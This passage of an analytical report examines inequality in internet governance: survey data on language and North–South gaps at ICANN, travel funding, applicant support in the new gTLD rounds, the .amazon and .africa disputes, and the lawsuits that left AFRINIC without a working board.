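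The interviewers asked about the five kinds of inequality that participants had raised most often in earlier interviews. Respondents rated each on a scale from 0 to 6. On language, for example, 3 meant that English skills made no difference to influence, and 6 meant that influence was highly skewed towards fluent speakers. Fewer than 2 per cent gave an answer below 3 on any of the five, so Jongen and Scholte dropped those answers and renumbered the rest from 0 (no inequality) to 3 (the greatest inequality). Respondents also rated how problematic each inequality was for ICANN, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (the most), and Jongen and Scholte recorded a 0 for anyone who saw no inequality.

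| Inequality | Average score (0–3) | Share giving the maximum | Share seeing none | How problematic (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.21 | 48.4% | 6.9% | 2.13 |
| Geopolitics (Global North and South) | 2.18 | 40.3% | 5.3% | 2.09 |
| Ethnicity or race | 1.36 | 16.4% | 29.2% | 1.61 |
| Age | 1.28 | 14.4% | 29.2% | 1.28 |
| Gender | 1.13 | 13.0% | 38.5% | 1.48 |

Language and geopolitics stand out clearly from the other problems, and they overlap. Among respondents from the Global North, 90.9 per cent had advanced English, compared with 68.9 per cent of those from the Global South. Several interviewees said that people with weaker English hesitate to take the microphone, and others felt that limited English hurt their chances of leading a working group. People with little English rated the language gap as a bigger problem (2.57) than fluent speakers did (2.04). One respondent, however,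 thought that "anybody can learn English anywhere".

That respondent underestimated the burden of working in English. ICANN provides interpretation at its public meetings, so delegates can follow the speeches. But the working groups do most of their drafting and arguing in English, and the choice between "may" and "shall" can decide what a company has to do. A trade ministry in Dakar would have to find an official who can argue about such wording in a third or fourth language, and would probably have to take that person off other work.

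Respondents rated their confidence in ICANN's current workings earlier in the interview, and Jongen and Scholte checked whether those who saw more inequality had less confidence. They found no significant link for language, age, gender or race. For geopolitical inequality, each extra point on the scale went with 37 per cent lower odds of reporting higher confidence. Among people who saw all five inequalities, each extra point on how problematic they found the North–South gap went with 55 per cent lower odds. Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability had a much stronger link to confidence than any of these perceptions of inequality. Before the interviewers brought up inequality, only 20 of the 467 respondents mentioned any of the five kinds when explaining their view of ICANN, and 11 of those talked about North and South.

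The sample is a poor basis for concluding that inequality hardly bothers people at ICANN, because it leaves out anyone who could not afford to come and anyone who came once or twice and gave up. Some respondents pointed to such absences themselves: "people who don't have English skills don't show up". Staff and directors made up more than a third of the interviews, and both tended to have more confidence in ICANN than community members did. Jongen and Scholte warn that their figures may understate the problem for such reasons. They also interviewed 61 people who work on internet governance outside ICANN. This group saw slightly more inequality by geopolitics (2.37) and language (2.36), but it is too small to settle much.

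The statistics may have missed a link, since the estimate for language pointed the same way as the one for geopolitics, though more weakly, and the analysis of problematic inequalities covered just 147 people. The exception for geopolitics also matters more here than the general finding, because governments complained about that inequality at WSIS. Even so, respondents from the Global South were no less confident in ICANN on average than those from the North. They may have given ICANN credit for its efforts on translation and underserved regions, which many respondents praised. Jongen and Scholte also raise the less flattering possibility that people included in an institution come to share its priorities.

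ICANN's insiders are expected to sympathise with demands for equality but rarely to insist on them. Respondents rated the importance of technical stability at 3.89 out of 4 and transparent decisions at 3.86. They gave 2.86 to promoting the internet's global spread, the goal closest to what poor countries asked for at the World Summit on the Information Society.

### Who comes, and who pays

ICANN holds three public meetings a year in different parts of the world. ICANN (2026) counted 1,939 people from 166 countries and territories at its June meeting in Seville, including 565 online. The figures below include ICANN staff, who raise the count for North America, where ICANN has its headquarters.

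| Region | Seville, in person | Seville, online | Average per meeting since 2020 | An earlier meeting in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 92 | 120 | 225 | 593 (Kigali, 2024) |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 220 | 170 | 453 | 1,098 (Mumbai, 2026) |
| Europe | 606 | 119 | 495 | 827 (Dublin, 2025) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 90 | 31 | 140 | 411 (Cancún, 2023) |
| North America | 366 | 125 | 566 | 874 (Seattle, 2025) |

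Participants from Africa made up about 7 per cent of in-person attendance at ICANN's Seville meeting and 21 per cent of online attendance. Africa's in-person share was similar in Mumbai in March, at 6.8 per cent, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 3.2 per cent, according to Lindqvist, ICANN's chief executive. African attendance at ICANN's Kigali meeting was almost three times that in Seville. Distance and cost clearly keep many people away, although some who came in Kigali were probably locals curious about a large conference, and may not have wanted to join a working group.

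One person can't cover a whole meeting. The Seville programme had 134 sessions totalling 182.5 hours over four days, so a delegate travelling alone had to miss most of it. A North American domain company can send several people and split the programme between them.

ICANN pays for some of the travel. The GAC's *Travel Assistance* (2020) provides for 40 funded places at each meeting, 35 for governments and five for observers such as the African Union Commission. Each place covers an economy flight, a hotel and a daily allowance, and a government can get only one. Small island states get priority, followed by the least developed countries and then other lower-income economies. There are more than forty least developed countries, so the 35 places would not cover even that group, and the GAC says that most meetings attract more applicants than it can fund.

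The rules address a complaint in *Louder Voices* that fellowships went to the wrong people. A government still authorises its traveller, but the GAC scores applications, giving points for leading a working group or taking part in ICANN's policy work. Travellers may have to take a short online course first, and must attend every full session of the GAC and fill in attendance forms. When places are short, support normally stops after three meetings in a row, except for vice-chairs. This spreads the money among more countries, but an official who has spent a year learning how ICANN works may lose funding just as they become useful.

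Civil society has less travel funding. At-Large, which represents individual internet users, has 29 funded places at each meeting, according to an ICANN community page. NCUC, the constituency for non-commercial users, can reimburse up to two members per meeting, for up to $2,000 each, after the trip. A member from Kampala has to pay for the flight and hotel upfront and cover anything above the limit.

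None of this pays for the weeks between meetings, when the working groups do most of their drafting. ICANN's *Travel Support Guidelines* acknowledge that participation requires time, energy and effort as well as money. A volunteer at a small NGO gives up the same hours as a company lawyer, but the lawyer's employer pays for them. The travel money may also become harder to protect. According to its *FY26 Budget* (2025), ICANN began to forecast a deficit in its 2024 financial year and cut staff in May 2024.

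ICANN also runs a fellowship programme, which has brought newcomers, many of them from poorer countries, to its meetings since 2007. Government delegates can apply too. No independent study appears to have tracked whether fellows go on to hold office in ICANN or change a policy. ICANN publishes its spending on funded travellers for each meeting, but that measures only attendance. A list of former fellows in office would not show the programme's effect either, because a committee that chooses promising people will pick some who would have reached office anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, checking which of them were still in the working groups five years later and whether any policy contained something they had proposed.

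## New domain names: fee discounts, and the dispute over .amazon

ICANN's occasional application rounds for new domain endings give some idea of who gains from ICANN, which attendance lists do not show. In each round, companies, governments and community groups can apply to run a new generic ending (gTLD), which, like .com, does not stand for a country. A successful applicant sets the prices and conditions for names under its ending and keeps most of the income. Some sell names to the public, while others keep the ending for their own brand.

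ICANN held large application rounds for new domain endings in 2012 and 2026. The first produced more than 1,200 endings. In the second, 13 applicants, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, want .agent, according to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*. People from poorer countries had argued for years in ICANN's committees and working groups that they could not afford to apply. ICANN then offered help, and the two rounds show how much they gained from it.

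### Counting applications and counting applicants

ICANN's *Overview of New gTLD Applications* (2012) lists 1,930 applications for 2012, 17 from Africa and 24 from Latin America and the Caribbean. In October 2026 ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) listed 1,615 applications from 481 applicants, of whom seven were African and nine Latin American or Caribbean. These figures don't show whether African interest fell, because the regional figures for 2012 count applications and those for 2026 count applicants, and one company can apply for many domain endings.

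A fairer comparison became possible on 17 November, when CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* gave the number of applications from each region. In *ICANN's New gTLD Program*, Touray (2012), a former ICANN board member, had counted nine African applicants in four countries for the earlier round. Between the two rounds, the number of African applications fell from 17 to 16, and the number of applicants from nine to seven. Applications from Latin America and the Caribbean fell by more than half.

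| Region | Applications, 2012 | Applications, November 2026 | Applicants, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17 (0.9%) | 16 (1.0%) | 7 (1.5%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 (1.2%) | 11 (0.7%) | 9 (1.9%) |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 303 (15.7%) | 215 (13.4%) | 156 (32.4%) |
| Europe | 675 (35.0%) | 504 (31.3%) | 111 (23.1%) |
| North America | 911 (47.2%) | 864 (53.7%) | 198 (41.2%) |
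| Total | 1,930 | 1,610 | 481 |

EconoTimes' *ICANN Sets March 16 Deadline for 2026 Domain Application Comments* (2026) reports that ICANN changed the total from 1,610 to 1,606 later on 17 November without explaining why. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Whether one counts applicants or applications matters most for Asia. Asia and the Pacific had a third of the applicants but 13 per cent of the applications, because its applicants filed fewer than one and a half applications each on average, while those from North America filed more than four. Africa's share is tiny by either measure. It filed less than 1 per cent of the applications in 2012, when, according to Touray, it had 7 per cent of the world's internet users.

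ICANN's regions are also only a rough guide to income, since Japan and Australia are in the same region as Bangladesh. Six of the nine African applicants in 2012 were South African, and more than half of the continent's 17 applications were for South African brands. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country, so the total of 17 overstates how much lower-income African countries took part in the 2012 round.

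The new endings will not bring many more languages online either. Applications for endings in non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, fell from 116 in 2012 to 22 in 2026. A GAC working group warned in October that the round might not bring the increase in linguistic and geographic diversity that ICANN's community had expected, according to CircleID's *Low IDN Applications Raise Concerns for ICANN’s 2026 New gTLD Round*.

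### Help with the fee

Applying for a new domain name in 2012 cost $185,000. ICANN had set the fee to recover its costs, and kept it despite repeated objections from the At-Large committee and people from developing countries. According to an At-Large paper on the ICANN Community site, the board agreed under pressure in Nairobi in March 2010 to set up a working group on help for poorer applicants. The group's volunteers reported in September 2011. The board adopted some of their recommendations and set aside $2 million, enough for up to 14 applicants. Applications opened in January 2012, about four months after the report.

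Three organisations asked for help with the application fee, and one got it. The DotKids Foundation paid $47,000 to apply for .kids, and ICANN covered the other $138,000. ICANN's reviewers turned down the applicants for .idn and .ummah. Asking for help was risky. According to ICANN's *Comprehensive Report on Prospective and Pipeline Applicants* (2025), the 2012 handbook barred applicants who failed the criteria for assistance from the whole round, with no right of appeal. A charity that could just about raise the full $185,000 would therefore have been foolish to ask for a discount.

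For 2026 ICANN raised the application fee for a new domain ending to $227,000 and offered discounts of 75 to 85 per cent, depending on how many applicants qualified, which would leave $34,050 to $56,750 to pay. Supported applicants can also get training, volunteer advisers, credit towards an auction if someone else wants the same ending, and lower fees once they run it, according to *56 bewilligte Unterstützungsanträge, 2012 war es einer* in the German newsletter Domain Brief.

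In August 2025 the GAC and At-Large, which represent governments and users, wrote jointly to the board to express "deep concern" about the programme's progress, according to CircleID's *New gTLD Program's Credibility Questioned Amid Weak Global Uptake*. Fewer than 20 applications had qualified, with three months to go. ICANN then moved the deadline from 19 November to 19 December, and by the end it had 78 requests. In March 2026 its staff proposed spending up to $4.9 million more, from the auctions of the 2012 round, so that the programme could support as many as 75 applicants. The board approved extra money on 26 March, according to CADE's *ICANN allocates additional funding to support applicants in 2026 domain name expansion* (2026). The joint letter may have helped secure the extra month and the money. Poorer governments can have this kind of influence in ICANN because extra help for applicants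 takes nothing from the companies in its working groups.

The final figures from ICANN (2026) show where the requests came from and what happened to them. "Unfinished" requests were still incomplete when the system closed.

| Region | Submitted | Approved | Ineligible | Withdrawn | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
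| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Europe | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| North America | 23 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 78 | 56 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

ICANN rejected very few requests. Africa and Latin America sent in only eleven between them, and none were rejected, so strict reviewing can't explain the low numbers from those regions. North America got twice as many approvals as Africa. Small businesses from less-developed economies received 25 of the 56 approvals. The programme was also open to non-profits and to businesses with a social purpose in rich countries, and all six approved social-purpose businesses were North American.

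An applicant's registered address doesn't always show where its founders live, though. In a comment on Murphy (2026), *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees*, Lucas Silva, one of the approved applicants, said that his two founders live in the United States and Brazil. He said they registered in the United States for its legal certainty and because donors there are easier to reach. ICANN's table lists them as North American. A mentor in the programme described another team with founders in several countries that faced the same choice. There may be more such cases, but nobody has counted them.

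Organisations approved for a discount did not have to apply for a domain, and by late August ICANN had not said how many of the 56 did. Latin America and the Caribbean had nine applicants and one approved discount request, so on ICANN's regional count at least eight of the nine paid the full fee. Africa had seven applicants and seven approvals, but these were probably not the same seven organisations. The applicants filed 16 applications between them, and a small organisation that needs help with one fee is unlikely to file several, so some approved African organisations probably dropped out. The GAC believes that some approved organisations did, though not specifically in Africa, because in October it asked ICANN to interview them and find out why.

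They may have run out of time to pay. Another commenter under Murphy's article, who said he sat on an ICANN team overseeing the round, wrote that all 56 got the smallest discount, 75 per cent. He said each then had seven days from the invoice to pay $54,750, and ICANN refused to extend the deadline. ICANN has not confirmed this in its figures. If he is right, a small non-profit in Lusaka that had hoped for the 85 per cent discount would have had a week to find about $20,000 more.

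ICANN's *2026 Round News* (2026) lists ICANN's own account of the programme under the title "Closes on a High Note". That description may be accurate by ICANN's own target. The GNSO had asked for supported applicants to get at least ten of the new endings, or 0.5 per cent of them. The target has no regional requirement, so ten American charities with one ending each would meet it.

### Why so few applied

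The At-Large paper blamed ICANN for most of the shortfall in 2012. Outreach came late and focused mainly on North America and Europe, while people in developing regions got a website and social media posts about a programme that was new to them and hard to understand. The three who asked for help were already active in ICANN. Touray also thought ICANN should have done more outreach, and said the quarrel over .africa had used up a lot of energy.

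The 2026 round was a fair test of that explanation. ICANN published an outreach plan in May 2024, almost two years before applications opened, and paid for social media campaigns in November 2024 and July 2025. Requests for help rose from three to 78, and requests from Africa rose from one to ten. Starting outreach earlier probably accounts for much of this increase, though promising a discount to many more people would have helped too. Yet the number of African applications for a domain ending did not rise.

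The effect of cost is harder to test. If the fee had been the main obstacle, 56 approved discounts should have brought more applicants from poor countries than the single discount did in 2012. But .kids, which received that discount, also paid about a quarter of the fee, so the price for a supported applicant barely changed between the rounds. Applicants also face costs beyond the fee. The At-Large paper lists translation, scarce consultants, travel to Los Angeles and the difficulty of raising capital. The winner must then run a registry for years before it earns much. The 2026 results show that a 75 per cent discount was not enough, but not whether a free application with funding for a year's running costs would have done better.

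The figures also fit a shortage of know-how. Besides the 78 organisations that submitted a request, 99 started one and never sent it. Three of the ten African requests were unfinished at the close. People may have struggled with a long technical form in English, but they may equally have read the form, worked out the finances and lost interest.

In 2012, John Levine suggested on an ICANN mailing list that Africans had looked at a substantial cost and dubious benefits and had made "a rational decision" to spend their money elsewhere. Prakash (2012), of India's Centre for Internet and Society, replied that the cost was even more substantial in Africa than in the United States, because the same dollars buy more in Africa. That reply is compatible with Levine's view, and it explains why a purchase that looked doubtful in the United States would look worse in Africa.

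Levine's explanation has held up well. New endings now have 52.9 million registered names, 13 per cent of the world total. That is an average of roughly 44,000 for each of the more than 1,200 endings, and most must have far fewer because a few are very popular. Interest in new endings fell almost everywhere between the rounds, by a quarter in Europe and by more in Asia. An organisation in Nairobi can register a web address under .ke or .org for a few dollars a year.

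But part of the reason a new ending pays badly in Africa is that the domain business there is so small. In 2012, by Touray's count, five of the 1,019 companies that ICANN had accredited to sell domain names were African. Some would-be applicants told At-Large's volunteers that they doubted they could get their names to market at all. The GNSO's guidance for the 2026 programme notes that people in developing countries may have no local seller and no way to pay online. Levine was probably right that staying out made sense, but a discount on the application fee does not change the conditions that made it sensible. The GAC wants ICANN's first findings on the drop-outs by March 2027, and those interviews should help to separate people who could not apply from those who chose not to.

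### Brazil and Peru against Amazon

Governments had more at stake over particular names. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. That November Brazil and Peru, with the support of Bolivia, Ecuador and Guyana, sent the company an "early warning", a notice that a GAC member can issue against an application. They argued that if one company owned the name, nobody could use it for the public good of the Amazon region, for example to protect the forest or to bring together websites about the people who live there.

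ICANN's rules did not give them a veto. Applicants for certain geographic names needed the support of the governments concerned, and the rules identified those names through lists of countries, capitals, provinces and world regions. The lists included the Brazilian state of Amazonas but not the English word "Amazon". Governments had discussed these rules with ICANN for years before the round opened, so Amazon could fairly say that it had followed rules the GAC had helped to shape.

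The countries then turned to the GAC, where they needed consensus. The United States blocked it at first, but in July 2013 it announced that it would stay neutral on several disputed names. At its meeting in Durban that month, the GAC advised ICANN's board by consensus that .amazon should not proceed. Brazil's diplomats had persuaded or worn down almost everyone else, but the advice carried full weight only because the United States chose not to object. In May 2014 a committee of the board rejected Amazon's applications.

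Other companies gave in sooner. The clothing company Patagonia withdrew its application for .patagonia in 2013, after Argentina and Chile had objected. Amazon had the money and patience to continue, and in 2016 it requested an independent review. In such a review, a panel of arbitrators decides whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws, but not who deserves a domain. Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can request a review if they can afford the lawyers.

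Amazon won in July 2017. The GAC had given no reasons for its advice, and the panel found that the board's committee had deferred to it without judging for itself whether there were good public policy reasons to refuse the applications. In the panel's view, a consensus of governments was not a sufficient reason to turn an applicant down. The panel recommended that the board reconsider the applications and make its own decision. The bylaws encouraged the board to follow the GAC's advice, but doing so had left its decision open to challenge.

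Amazon then spent two more years in talks with the eight members of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, the regional body for the countries that share the river basin. Amazon offered to block sensitive names, to support a future application for endings such as .amazonia, and to give the region e-readers and web hosting worth about $5 million. The governments refused because they wanted a share in running the domain, which Amazon would not give them. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's latest plan without the countries' agreement, over protests from Brazil and others. Colombia asked the board to reconsider, without success. ICANN signed the contract in December 2019, and .amazon went live in 2020.

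Amazon must block up to 1,500 names that matter to the region's culture and heritage. Each of the eight countries, along with the treaty organisation, may also use one name of its own for information, but not for trade. Amazon's first application offered neither concession, so the countries had real influence, and it is better documented than most. But it took eight governments seven years of diplomacy to win these concessions from one company, while Amazon waited for the name.

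These countries were not weak by the standards of the G77 either. Most of the eight are upper-middle-income or richer, and Brazil had more experience arguing about domain names than almost any other government in the developing world. In a multilateral body, eight governments that agreed and faced no opposing votes would usually have expected a better result. At ICANN, the board made the decision, and the governments could not review Amazon's commercial plans or take part in its contract. A defender of ICANN would answer that Amazon had broken no rule, and that governments should not be able to take a lawful name from a company by saying they dislike the idea. The 2017 panel left open the possibility of a refusal but asked for reasons, and the GAC could have given some in 2013.

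### .africa, where the governments won

Governments fared better over .africa because the continent's name was on the lists, so an applicant needed support from at least 60 per cent of African governments. The African Union backed one of the two applicants, ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit that already ran much of South Africa's own domain. The other was DotConnectAfrica, whose founder, Sophia Bekele, had campaigned for the name for years. In April 2013 the GAC advised by consensus against DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped it.

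DotConnectAfrica asked for an independent review and won in July 2015. The panel found that the board had acted on the GAC's objection without examining it properly, and a panel would find the same in Amazon's case two years later. ICANN then resumed work on the application but rejected it because DotConnectAfrica could not show that enough African governments supported it. ZA Central Registry got the domain, which opened in 2017. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost before any trial of its evidence, because the judges held it to its lawyers' argument during the review that it had no right to go to court.

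In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026), Bekele alleges that ICANN's staff behaved improperly, that its chief executive quietly rewrote endorsements, and that ICANN advised the African Union to join the GAC so it could oppose her there. No court has ruled on the evidence, and she is an interested party who lost a valuable domain. Her account is still useful on points that do not depend on her motives. She says that a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees and that winners often gain nothing. For example, the company that applied for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and an order for $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still refused the domains. Amazon was the exception, winning its review and then getting what it had applied for.

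In Bekele's view, outsiders turned an African body against an African applicant for .africa. Supporters of the African Union's choice would say that Africa's governments were entitled to pick an operator for the continent's name. ICANN's rules favored the governments, which fits a multilateral view of who speaks for Africa better than a multistakeholder one. The governments also had an advantage from the start. Years before anyone applied, someone had made sure that the rules would protect the names of continents, but nobody had done this for the names of rivers and rainforests.

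## AFRINIC: Africa's internet address registry in court

African networks get their internet addresses from the African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), which they run themselves. AFRINIC is a non-profit company in Mauritius that serves Africa and the Indian Ocean. It is one of five regional registries that get addresses from ICANN, pass them on in smaller blocks and keep public records of who holds each block. Because its members and board are African, it should have escaped most of the complaints that poorer countries made about ICANN. Yet it went more than three years without a working board, largely because of lawsuits by one of its members and that member's associates.

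The lawsuits began over IPv4 addresses, the older of the two kinds in use. Only about 4.3 billion exist. The newer kind, IPv6, is practically unlimited, but much of the internet still depends on IPv4, so companies that need more addresses often have to buy or rent them. In 2015 the North American registry ran out, and AFRINIC became the only one still able to hand out IPv4 addresses freely. Its members paid modest fees for addresses they could rent out at market prices. Africa has less than 6 per cent of the world's IPv4 addresses, according to AFRINIC (2022).

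AFRINIC had 2,506 members at the end of 2025, mostly internet providers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The members elect eight unpaid directors, six from different parts of the region and two from anywhere in it. The chief executive holds a ninth seat. Both members and outsiders can help draft the rules for giving out addresses.

### From a letter to a receiver

Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by a Chinese businessman, Lu Heng, received its first block of addresses from AFRINIC in July 2013 and three more over the next three years. The four blocks total 6,291,456 addresses, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. That is about eight times what AFRINIC had left at the end of 2025, and thirty years' supply at that year's rate of allocation. Cloud Innovation mostly leases its addresses to other companies. Measurements reported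 in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* linked it to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses found in use outside Africa.

In June 2020 AFRINIC wrote to Cloud Innovation about what it saw as breaches of its member service agreement. On 10 March 2021 it declared the company in breach, a step towards taking the addresses back. Cloud Innovation went to the Supreme Court of Mauritius and won an injunction within three weeks. The court set that injunction aside in July, and AFRINIC won the appeal in February 2022, according to its chief executive's update to members, *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* (Kayihura, 2022). But Cloud Innovation says another order from 2021 barred AFRINIC from ending the company's membership or reclaiming its addresses.

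Cloud Innovation also had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen for a time in July 2021. In September it asked the court to hold AFRINIC's undistributed addresses as security for its claims, but the request failed. By AFRINIC's count, Lu and his associates had brought more than 25 lawsuits by August 2022.

Two orders about elections in 2022 did more damage than any of these. In May the court stopped AFRINIC from electing directors at its annual meeting, in a case brought by Larus Cloud Service, a company associated with Cloud Innovation. Some directors' terms then ran out with nobody to replace them. In June an interim order in another company's case helped leave the board without a quorum, the minimum number of directors it needs to make decisions. AFRINIC later lost its chief executive and had no board to appoint another.

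In March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under a court's supervision. The court appointed one that September and told them to organise elections. A former director appealed on AFRINIC's behalf, and the old management carried on until the appeal failed in October 2024. In February 2025, again at Cloud Innovation's request, the court replaced the first receiver with an accountant, Gowtamsingh Dabee.

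### Two elections in one year

Dabee opened online voting on 18 June 2025. To register for it, members had to supply notarised statements of authority. *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, calls this process relatively complicated. The rules for voting in person, on 23 June, were looser. AFRINIC's bylaws let a member carry proxies for at most five others, but in this election anyone with a power of attorney could also vote on a member's behalf, and there was no limit on how many powers of attorney one person could bring.

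People reportedly arrived with large numbers of powers of attorney. Some members came to vote and found that somebody had already presented one in their name, according to complaints that ICANN's chief executive, Lindqvist, passed on to Dabee in *ICANN's Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology* (2025). Dabee found at least one forgery and annulled the election on 25 June. BTW Media's *How the Supreme Court of Mauritius became a global defender* blames the annulment on "a single unverified proxy vote" and complains that it threw out legitimate votes. ICANN understands that Lu funds BTW Media. Dabee said he could not formally report how far the irregularities went, which made BTW Media's complaint harder to answer.

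The Number Resource Society, a group with direct ties to Lu, also campaigned in the election. It sent members a list of candidates it endorsed, and ICANN saw a copy with AFRINIC's logo on it. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025), from a group of American academics, accuses the society of trying "to sway, and sometimes buy, votes". Just before the election, ICANN had asked the court to remove the chair of the committee vetting the candidates and to appoint neutral replacements who had not been involved in the question of Cloud Innovation's membership. The judge ruled that ICANN had no standing to ask and that AFRINIC could not go on without a board. ICANN later complained that nobody on the committee came from AFRINIC's region.

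In July Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to wind AFRINIC up, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that depended on the registry. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by designating AFRINIC a "declared company", which allowed the government to send in an inspector, though BTW Media reports that the Supreme Court blocked the inspector. The court also rejected two attempts to stop a second election and appointed Mauritius's electoral commissioner to supervise it. On 12 September 2025 members finally got a board of eight directors, from six African countries. The successful election cost $111,000, compared with $932,000 for the annulled one.

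The litigation continued under the new board. Dabee asked the court in October 2025 to discharge him, but Cloud Innovation objected, and AFRINIC was still in receivership in late 2026. According to AFRINIC, Cloud Innovation has also challenged the board's election and asked the court to stop AFRINIC from handing out addresses to anyone. In May 2026 the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation after its subsidiary Larus publicly claimed that the court had authorised the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses (AFRINIC, 2026). The court allowed ICANN to join the winding-up case the same day.

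AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation also dispute whether Cloud Innovation should be listed as a member in Mauritius's company register. AFRINIC's ordinary members, called "resource members", hold addresses and vote in its elections. A member entered in the company register can claim further rights under company law, including over the appointment of directors. Cloud Innovation appeared there in April 2025, the only resource member to do so. Its entry was removed in June but reappeared on 9 October 2026. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, which, in the company's published transcription, requires the registrar to add it. AFRINIC had cited the same order as proof that its receiver was correcting the mistaken April entry, and it points to a ruling eight days later that described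 Cloud Innovation as simply a resource member. The receiver has demanded that the registrar remove the entry.

### Who broke the agreement

After more than five years of lawsuits, the Supreme Court has not settled who broke the service agreement. AFRINIC argues that it issued the addresses for needs in its region and that Cloud Innovation used them for something else. It also says that most of the addresses in a sample hosted sites connected to child sexual abuse material, illegal gambling or pirated video. ICANN supports AFRINIC on the principle that addresses should go only to networks that need them, arguing that this discourages hoarding.

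Cloud Innovation says AFRINIC was the one in breach, because it threatened to expel a member and take its addresses without proper grounds. The company still asks what legal basis AFRINIC had in 2021 for demanding that it monitor websites, and why AFRINIC would not identify the addresses concerned. *Receiver restored* (2024), by the company's barristers at Wilberforce Chambers, describes an attempt to "forfeit its valuable internet resources". The company has brought a shareholder oppression claim in response.

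Part of this case is reasonable. If a registry can cancel a member's addresses on its own reading of a contract, the member's customers may lose their connections through no fault of their own, so a court should be able to check that power. But protecting Cloud Innovation's addresses did not require stopping AFRINIC's elections or its supply of addresses to everyone else. In 2022, Lu wrote in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* that he opposed AFRINIC's leadership, not the institution, and that many of his businesses depended on the registries. Three years later, with that leadership gone, his company asked a court to dissolve AFRINIC.

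### Why the lawsuits worked

AFRINIC is small, with 42 staff and revenue of $6.3 million in 2025. It spent $878,000 on outside lawyers that year but still made a surplus and ended the year with $18.3 million in reserves. Legal costs hurt it, and it would have suffered more if its accounts had stayed frozen, but its bylaws were the greater weakness.

A party can get an interim order without winning its case, because the judge only has to decide that something should wait until the court has heard the argument. Most companies can survive a delayed meeting, but AFRINIC's directors served fixed terms, and the bylaws offered no workable way to keep a board in place if a court blocked the vote. Without a quorum, the board could not approve a budget, hire a chief executive or adopt new rules, and it became unclear who could defend AFRINIC in court. When the former director appealed against the receivership,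 Cloud Innovation's first objection was that the lawyer appearing for AFRINIC had no standing to do so, according to the opening of the Supreme Court of Mauritius' judgment in *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024). The lack of directors then became an argument for keeping the receiver.

This is an unusual form of capture, because Cloud Innovation could protect its addresses by stopping AFRINIC from making decisions, without having to control what it decided. Much of the harm fell on other members. AFRINIC approved no new members from September 2024 until June 2025, and no board ratified a 2020 proposal on transferring addresses until 2026. Staff kept critical services running more than 99.7 per cent of the time in 2025, so most internet users in Africa would not have noticed a problem.

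African networks had formal control of AFRINIC throughout, but few of them used it. Only 116 member organisations, fewer than one in twenty, were on the mailing list where members discuss address policy. The September election drew 484 voters, a turnout AFRINIC called unprecedentedly high. At that turnout, a campaign with 250 powers of attorney could probably have chosen the whole board. A small internet provider in Niamey has little reason to keep up with a registry's bylaws until it needs more addresses, whereas Cloud Innovation's business depended on them.

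AFRINIC also harmed itself in ways unrelated to Cloud Innovation's lawsuits. In 2019 journalists and a private investigator traced millions of African addresses that had passed improperly to outsiders, and a senior AFRINIC official resigned after accusations that he had helped to sell them. AFRINIC's own audit found that more than two million had come from its unissued stock. Weak record-keeping and poor supervision explain that loss better than litigation does. AFRINIC had also approved all four of Cloud Innovation's blocks. CircleID's *Afrinic Faces Receivership Amidst Legal Battles* (2023) adds that the registry clashed with Mauritian standards of corporate governance and ignored repeated warnings. These failures lost AFRINIC goodwill and strengthened its critics' case, but they did not stop its elections.

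### The other registries, and the reforms

APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, faced a vote campaign by the same society. In 2023 its executive council changed the bylaws to deal with abusive conduct in elections, according to the automated summary of an IGF session in Digital Watch's *Overcoming the Global Digital Divide?*. APNIC could do this because its council could still meet and vote, while AFRINIC's board had by then lacked a quorum for more than a year. The other registries also had little or no free IPv4 left to fight over, and Anriette Esterhuysen, a South African civil society veteran, told the same session that AFRINIC had a much smaller constituency. None of the others has faced a comparable series of lawsuits, so nobody knows how well their bylaws would hold up.

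They could do little for AFRINIC. The document under which ICANN recognises registries dates from 2001 and deals mainly with setting up new ones. When Cloud Innovation won the appeal that restored the receiver in 2024, the registries' joint body, the NRO, welcomed the ruling because it was expected to lead to an election.

The registries have since drafted a replacement that covers how a registry keeps or loses its recognition. Their advisory council delivered the third version in mid-2026, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements (2026)*. ICANN has also suggested that every registry deposit copies of its records with a trusted third party, so that members of a failed registry would still have proof of what they hold. Both would protect African networks if AFRINIC collapsed. The power to withdraw recognition would also give people outside Africa more say over whether the continent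 keeps its own registry.

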